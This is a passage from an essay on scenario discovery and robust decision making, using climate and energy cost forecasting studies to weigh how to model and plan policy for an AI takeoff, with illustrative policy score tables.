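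Researchers varied six factors in a model of the world economy, including population, fossil fuel supplies and how quickly poor countries catch up with rich ones. Two factors had three possible values and four had two, which gives 3² × 2⁴ = 144 runs. One run failed, leaving 143. The model couldn't represent inequality within countries, so they combined each remaining run with each of two assumptions about it, making 286 scenarios.

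They used total carbon dioxide emissions without climate policy to measure the difficulty of reducing emissions, and the incomes of the poorest fifth of people in a group of developing countries to measure the difficulty of adapting. The algorithm then searched for the factors behind each category.

The results were clearest for the category in which emissions are low but adaptation is hard. Rising inequality, slow catch-up by poor countries and modest energy use, with a smaller role for population, gave coverage and density of about 90 percent each. For the middle category, coverage was only 45 percent, so more than half of its scenarios came about in other ways. A moderate takeoff could also come about in different ways, such as strong feedback with few chips or weak feedback with many. A single story about a moderate takeoff would then describe only one of several different futures.

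Some factors that experts might have built a storyline around turned out to matter little. Scarce oil increased emissions by pushing the model's economy toward coal, but it also raised energy prices, which encouraged efficiency, and the two effects roughly canceled. Better low-carbon technology also had a limited effect, because it lowered energy prices, which slowed improvements in efficiency.

Other results followed partly from how the researchers set up the analysis. Inequality mattered in all five categories partly because they had used it to calculate the incomes of the poorest fifth. It had no effect on growth or emissions because they added it after the model had run. If a takeoff modeler added a government's response in the same way, a restriction on AI would not change the modeled pace of AI progress.

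The choice of measures made a large difference. Rozenberg and colleagues repeated the analysis using the economic cost of reducing emissions and the share of jobs in agriculture. Low-carbon technology now mattered in four of the five categories. Only 44 of the 286 scenarios fell into the same category under both pairs of measures. Someone building a takeoff model likewise has to decide which runs matter, such as those with a short takeoff, high unemployment or the loss of human control. Each choice could lead to a different story from the same runs.

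The model also produced few futures that combined fast growth with high emissions, because heavy energy use raised prices and slowed growth. Working from experts' judgments, Schweizer had found very carbon-intensive futures perfectly consistent. The two analyses define these futures differently, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but a planner's view of how seriously to take such a future could differ considerably depending on which one they used. Rozenberg and colleagues wanted to repeat their analysis with several models because the combinations that look coherent depend on how a model works.

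### Choosing a policy that works in many futures

Scenario discovery is often one step in robust decision making. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, ask which actions today will serve long-term interests rather than what the long-term future will bring. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, contrast this approach with the usual practice of planning for a best-estimate future.

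Analysts start with a list of possible policies and test each one in many futures, using more than one model where experts disagree about the equations. They then use scenario discovery to find the conditions in which a promising policy fails. *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support* (Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015) defines these scenarios as sets of futures in which a proposed policy misses its goals. The analysts revise the policy for those futures and test it again.

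Here is a small example about AI with invented scores from 0 to 10, where 5 is the lowest acceptable result.

| Policy | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff, visible to the public | Fast takeoff, hidden inside a company |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new rules | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Pause development now | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Pause if public data show acceleration | 9 | 8 | 2 |
| Pause if inspectors find acceleration | 8 | 8 | 6 |

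Someone confident of a slow takeoff would choose no new rules. A pause that depends on public data does almost as well in that case and much better in a visible fast takeoff, but it fails if the takeoff is hidden. Adding inspectors deals with that failure but lowers the score by a point if takeoff is slow. The pause with inspectors is the only policy that is acceptable in all three futures, though it isn't the best one for a slow takeoff or a hidden one.

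The conclusion still depends on judgments. If the lowest acceptable score were 7, no policy would pass. The scores may also reflect what the analysts already believe about inspections. Robust decision making removes the need to agree on a single forecast, but people must still either agree on how to measure success or repeat the analysis with different measures.

### Whether leaving out probabilities hides them

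Schweizer criticizes scenario builders who refuse to judge likelihood and present all their scenarios as equally plausible. Policymakers need some idea of likelihood to weigh costs against benefits. If nobody gives them one, they may treat four equally plausible storylines as having a 25 percent chance each, although no one estimated that figure. Analysts also have to decide which futures to include, and leaving one out has the same effect on the decision as giving it a probability of zero. If the example left out the hidden takeoff, the pause based on public data would look better than the one with inspectors.

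Rozenberg and colleagues reply that estimating the probabilities of long-term climate scenarios does not seem feasible. They add that focusing on the most likely scenarios would exclude unlikely disasters, which may be the ones policymakers most need to prepare for. Schweizer agrees that forecasts have a poor record. Old long-term forecasts of US energy demand were, on average, nearly 75 percent above actual demand. But Schweizer sees this as a reason to improve experts' probability estimates.

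Analysts can also bring in probabilities at the end by calculating how likely a future would have to be to change the decision. If the two kinds of fast takeoff in the example are equally likely, the policy with the highest average score depends on the total chance of a fast takeoff.

| Chance of a fast takeoff | Policy with the highest average score |
|---|---|
| Below 22% | No new rules |
| 22% to 33% | Pause if public data show acceleration |
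| 33% to 80% | Pause if inspectors find acceleration |
| Above 80% | Pause development now |

Someone who puts the chance at 40 percent and someone who puts it at 70 percent would choose the same policy, so they don't need to settle their disagreement first. Sytsma's RAND study used similar reasoning when it calculated how valuable Tool World's safety would have to be to make up for slower growth, without estimating the chance of a catastrophe.

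This is a good answer to people who want a probability before any analysis begins. It doesn't help with a future that nobody thought to include, because analysts can't calculate a threshold for it. Story writers may be useful here because they can suggest futures that a model's equations exclude.

### Forecasts of energy costs compared with the results

Energy researchers have compared experts with simple models directly. The models rely on two regularities. Under Wright's law, a technology's cost falls by a fixed percentage each time its cumulative production doubles:

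$$C = C_0 \left(\frac{Q}{Q_0}\right)^{-w}$$

Here *C* is the cost, *Q* is cumulative production and the subscript 0 marks today's values. If *w* is 0.32, each doubling of cumulative production makes the technology about 20 percent cheaper. Under the general form of Moore's law, the cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, regardless of production.

Wright's law and a time trend fitted to the same data give the same forecast while production grows steadily. If production doubles every two years and each doubling cuts the cost by 20 percent, both forecast that the cost after six years will be 51 percent of its starting value. But if governments subsidize the technology and production starts doubling every year, Wright's law gives 26 percent after six years, while the time trend still gives 51 percent.

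*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six such laws on 62 technologies by making forecasts from past data and comparing them with later costs. Forecasts based on Wright's law were the most accurate.

In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared models of this kind with experts. They used four model-based methods, some based on production and some on time. The experts' forecasts came from structured surveys that asked for a range of possible costs. They generated model forecasts from various past years, up to ten years before 2019, and compared both kinds of forecast with actual costs in 2019.

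CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?* lists the only six technologies that had both the surveys and the cost data needed: nuclear electricity, solar modules, onshore wind, offshore wind and two kinds of electrolyzer, a device that uses electricity to make hydrogen from water.

The models forecast costs better overall than the experts did. Their 5th-to-95th percentile ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. Such ranges should contain it nine times in ten if they are well calibrated. The models' median forecasts were also closer to the actual cost for five of the six technologies, according to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*.

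However, both methods underestimated progress. For five of the six technologies, the median forecasts were higher than actual costs in 2019. Meng and colleagues suggest that policies, markets and social pressure had changed the energy sector in ways that past data didn't reflect and that experts didn't foresee.

They also produced 2030 forecasts for ten technologies. The experts' ranges again tended to be narrower than the models'. The models' cost forecasts were lower than the experts' for more modular technologies, which companies build from many small identical units, and higher for less modular ones. It will be a few years before anyone can score these forecasts.

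The researchers warn against concluding that models generally forecast better than experts. Some of the experts' ranges contained the actual cost, and the six technologies are related. Solar and wind power benefited from many of the same policies, and demand for electrolyzers depends partly on cheap electricity. If the forecast errors had a correlation of 0.5, the six results would provide only as much evidence as about 1.7 independent ones.

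Wind power costs also fell far more between 2015 and 2020 than experts had predicted in a 2015 survey. In a new survey, experts expected costs in 2050 to be half of what the earlier survey had predicted, according to *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* (2021). The 30-year outlook had changed greatly after five years of data, much as Lifland's median for AGI moved almost three decades earlier between 2021 and early 2025.

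Even well-tested equations require judgment to apply. *The structure of technological learning*, a study of electrolyzer costs, found that the same learning rate can give very different forecasts depending on which technologies are assumed to share experience. Suppose cost falls by 20 percent each time the number of installed units doubles. Companies have installed 1 unit of one type of electrolyzer and 6 of another, and the first type then grows to 8 units while the second stays at 6. If the first type's cost depends only on its own installations, they have doubled three times and the cost falls by 49 percent. If its cost depends on installations of both types, the total has doubled only once, from 7 to 14, and the cost falls by 20 percent.

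### How much of this applies to AI takeoff

Meng and colleagues compared two ways of producing numbers. Their experts estimated costs and didn't write narratives, so the results are little help in deciding whether a scenario team should start with one. The results suggest that where past data exist, a team should check its experts' numbers against a simple trend and widen any range the experts gave without using such a trend. Takeoff forecasters can do this for chip supplies, revenue and time horizons.

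Researchers who forecast AI takeoff have less data than those who forecast technology and energy costs. Nagy and colleagues could rank their laws because they had records for 62 technologies, including many finished episodes of progress. Whitfill and Wu had 27 observations from four AI companies, and those observations supported two opposite conclusions about whether labor can replace computing power. Meng and colleagues compared old forecasts of energy costs with the actual costs, but nobody can yet do the same for takeoff forecasts. Energy researchers could also all measure their outcome in money, while AI researchers still disagree about how to measure progress.

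The feedback in a takeoff creates a further difficulty. Energy has feedback too, because cheaper solar panels sell better and higher production makes them cheaper. If each 1 percent fall in cost raises yearly production by ε percent, Wright's law gives

$$\frac{dQ}{dt} \propto Q^{w\varepsilon}$$

which has the same form as the takeoff equation for research. With *w* at 0.32, growth would run away if ε stayed above about 3.1. Energy forecasters can often avoid this problem by taking production from a separate projection. Takeoff modelers can't, because AI does the research that improves AI, and the strength of that loop is what they most need to know.

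The shared error in the energy forecasts is probably the most relevant result. Expert judgment and trend extrapolation both rely on the past, so they can agree and still be wrong when the causes of progress change, as they would if AI took over research. Forecasters have underestimated AI progress on many measures, but simply moving every date earlier would be the wrong correction, since *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred on most of the quantities its authors graded.

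Energy researchers have also found a better way to use experts when data are scarce. In *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, Sievert and colleagues ask experts how complex a technology's design is and how much it must be customized for each project, then use technologies with similar traits to estimate how fast its costs will fall. When they tested the method on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected cost ranges overlapped with 83 to 100 percent of the actual costs.

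AI researchers could likewise tell a scenario team how long a training cycle takes or how much of their work a computer can check. They probably know these things better than they know the date of superintelligence. But Sievert and colleagues could convert traits into rates because they had data on many other technologies. A takeoff team would still have to guess how the researchers' answers affect takeoff speed.

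### Scenario discovery in a takeoff model

Tadepalli's published results are detailed enough for a simple version of scenario discovery. About 98,000 of the 200,000 draws in that model produce an intelligence explosion, and sorting the draws by efficiency progress gives two possible conditions:

| Condition on efficiency progress | Draws that meet it | Explosions among those draws | Coverage | Density |
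|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not in the slowest fifth | 160,000 | 98,000 | 100% | 61% |
| In the fastest fifth | 40,000 | 34,000 | 35% | 85% |

Fast efficiency progress makes an explosion likely in this model, but nearly two-thirds of the explosions happen without it. Policymakers who read a story that starts with extraordinary efficiency gains would therefore see only a minority of the model's explosions. Very slow efficiency progress is more informative, because no draw with it produces an explosion. Both results depend on Tadepalli's input ranges and on a model that leaves out the computing power needed for experiments. Repeating the analysis with the AI Futures Model, which includes that computing power, would test whether efficiency progress still matters as much.

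Robust policies may be harder to use in a takeoff than in climate planning, because they often rely on noticing a change and responding to it. A coastal city can watch the sea level for ten years before raising a wall. METR's team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic assessing how fast its research was accelerating. If a takeoff lasted a year, a similar assessment would take up about a fifth of that time before a government could begin to decide what to do. The inspectors' score of 6 in a hidden takeoff assumes that they finish in time.
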